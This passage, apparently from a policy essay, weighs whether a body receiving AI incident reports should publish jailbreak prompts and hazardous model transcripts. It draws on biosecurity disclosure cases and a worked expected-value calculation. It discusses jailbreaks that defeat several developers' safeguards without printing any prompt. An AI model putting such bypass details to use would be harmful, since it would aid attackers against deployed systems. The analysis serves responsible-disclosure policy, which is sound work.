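| Could they use it? | Yes, by pasting it in | Only with practical skill |
| Would more people work on a solution? | Yes, at developers who haven't heard of it | Hardly any |
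| Does a solution exist? | A partial one, which blocks most variants | None that developers can supply |
| Is the solution cheap to spread? | Yes for models that companies host, no for downloaded copies | No, since vaccines and treatments take years |

The prompt therefore looks somewhat like a software flaw, at least on a hosted model, while the transcripts look like a biological hazard. This difference is a good reason not to adopt a single disclosure rule for all AI reports.

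The framework lists what to consider but doesn't explain how to weigh a large advantage to defenders on one factor against a large advantage to attackers on another. It was also written about publishing research to everybody, whereas a receiving body can choose its audience. If 20 engineers can provide most of the defence, the body can tell only them and avoid the danger of telling the public.

AI may also have become more like software since 2019, because Anthropic blocked the technique in the Amazon report about as fast as many software companies patch flaws. But such blocks are incomplete, so the comparison with software only partly supports openness.

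### The case for openness

Sharing details only with a chosen group can exclude people who could help. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to control mice published a paper describing a genetic change that made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, kill vaccinated mice. Some people thought terrorists could learn from the paper how to defeat the smallpox vaccine. Others thought it helped defenders, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs. The researchers couldn't have sent the paper privately to the right drug developers, because they couldn't have known in advance who would respond.

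Outsiders also catch mistakes. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise. At their request, the journal published the work without the gene sequence because no effective antitoxin was known. Lewis and colleagues point out that this left fewer groups able to develop one. Other laboratories eventually received the organism and found that the toxin was more similar to known types than the first papers had claimed, and that an existing antitoxin worked against it.

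This is the best evidence here that withholding can backfire, since people believed the threat was much larger than it was. Still, the other laboratories corrected the error after somebody shared the organism with them, not because of a public release. The case supports letting independent specialists check a hazard claim, as the inspector's second biology specialist would check the tester's transcripts, more than it supports full openness. The case was also chosen in hindsight. If the toxin had resisted every antitoxin, more people would have called the restriction prudent, although it would still have slowed the search for a treatment.

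There is less evidence in AI than in software that publicity makes companies fix problems, since one or two jailbreak cases can't show whether a deadline sped up the fix. A public list of developers with unanswered reports would probably embarrass C more than a description of the prompt would.

### The case for restraint

A body that withholds a detail can release it next month, but it can't take back a detail that it has released. This makes waiting valuable whenever the body expects to learn something soon. Suppose that publishing the weakness would lower the chance of an attack by 0.2 percentage points. Suppose too that there is a 50% chance that attackers already know the weakness, so that publishing adds no danger, and a 50% chance that it is new, so that publishing adds 0.3 points. If the body publishes today, the average gain is

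0.2 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.05

If staff first spend two weeks checking the literature, and publish only if the weakness is known, the average gain is

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

minus a very small loss for the two weeks. Waiting is better even though publishing at once would also have done some good. This argument fails if attackers are already using the pattern, because then each day of waiting costs more. It also fails if nobody actually does the checking, which is how a temporary restriction turns into a permanent one.

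Lewis and colleagues think the value of hiding an easily found technique depends on who the likely attackers are. Hiding it is pointless if they are few and sophisticated, because they will find it themselves, but it can help when there are many unsophisticated attackers, since even a small obstacle would stop many of them. A prompt that a skilled tester could rediscover in an afternoon may therefore still be worth keeping from the public, though there is little point in hiding it from a hostile state.

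They also compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. A transcript that explains an easy, textbook step of a weapons process therefore matters less than one that explains the step where most attempts fail. A specialist can recognize this difference, which doesn't show up in a count of forbidden answers. The danger can also grow as laboratory techniques become cheaper, so a body that releases a harmless-looking transcript today may regret it in ten years.

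Even a warning without technical details can give people ideas. Lewis and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that the treaty banning germ warfare convinced Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and that American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. Historians have to infer these motives, but both examples support Bostrom's warning about attention hazards.

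The main weakness of the case for restraint is that it can justify almost any secrecy if the imagined attack is bad enough. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing a million people is an expected 0.001 deaths, which a modest benefit outweighs. Arguments from the size of K alone leave out m. Lewis and colleagues hold that uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution, but they also say that too much caution over the toxin made it harder to assess. These positions are consistent if the body restricts public access but sends the material to enough outside specialists to reduce the uncertainty.

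### Repeated accidents

When a laboratory or company hides an accident, others may have the same one. The Australian government considered this when it decided that publishing the mousepox paper was safer, since another group might have made a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly hazardous result, destroyed their virus stocks and never published it. These accounts are anecdotal, and it is hard to see how anyone could count hidden accidents. Another Australian group argued that the mousepox result was predictable, which would make the warning less useful.

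AI developers have some weaknesses in common, since the same jailbreak wording has worked on several companies' services. A developer that fixes a problem and tells nobody therefore probably leaves its rivals to discover it through their own incidents, though how often that happens is unknown. A rival can usually avoid repeating a mistake if it knows the general weakness, and it rarely needs the prompt. By the figures above, even if the weakness were certain to leak, the harm would not outweigh the benefit of telling the engineers.

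### When a hazard claim hides embarrassment

In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia during a test flight of secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians who died sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal military secrets. In 1953 the Supreme Court sided with the government in *United States v. Reynolds* without reading the report. The government later declassified it, and the daughter of one victim found it in 2000. It had no technical details of the secret equipment, but it did say the aircraft hadn't been safe to fly because nobody had made changes meant to prevent engine fires.

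The families went back to court and lost. The judges thought the Air Force might honestly have worried about revealing how the B-29 itself worked. So even in this case, with the full report public, nobody proved bad faith. Hazard claims are hard to police because even a sincere one can protect the people who make it from blame.

People can also withhold details for financial gain. In a commentary on the botulinum case, which Lewis and colleagues quote, the microbiologist Paul Keim wrote that it is unethical to hold back competing researchers "for personal, professional, or commercial motives". He was stating a principle, and the quoted passage doesn't show that anyone in that case broke it.

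There is little evidence either way about AI developers. OpenAI's usual reason for removing details from METR's account was to protect its intellectual property, which openly serves its own interest. When a developer cites public safety, as California allows, or a government classifies the file, hardly any outsider can check whether disclosure would be dangerous.

The release formula offers a partial check, because an honest hazard claim is a claim about m. Whoever makes it should be able to write down what kind of attacker would gain, what the attacker could do with the detail that he can't do now, and when that will stop being true. For the tester's prompt, this takes three sentences. Suppose C had instead asked the body to withhold the date on which it received the first warning. While its model was still open, C could say that the date would point attackers to it. Once the fix had passed,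 C could no longer describe anything an attacker would gain, and the body should publish the date.

A person with no stake in the incident should judge these statements, and the body should publish how many are rejected each year. A count of zero would suggest either that developers were very honest or that the judge accepted every statement.

### Reporters who go public

A body that receives incident reports depends on people who could publish the details themselves. Little stops the tester from posting her prompt, apart from any agreement she has signed. CERT/CC has found that frustrated researchers often publish software flaws, but nobody seems to have counted how many publish jailbreaks. Lewis and colleagues note that a loud public argument over whether somebody should have released something also gives people who want notoriety a reason to publish.

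In the worked example, keeping the weakness from the public while C's model is still vulnerable avoids a net harm of 0.2 points, because disclosure would add 0.4 points of danger and 0.2 of benefit. But the tester also knows about the weakness and may want to talk about it. If the body's refusal raises the chance that she posts the exact prompt by 10 percentage points, it adds 0.3 points of danger (10% of 3), which leaves the public less safe overall. The break-even point is an increase of about 7 percentage points.

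The body can't measure that percentage, but limiting her silence to 180 days should lower it, as should crediting her by name if she wants. If she asks to speak earlier, staff should compare what she wants to say with what she could post if they refused.
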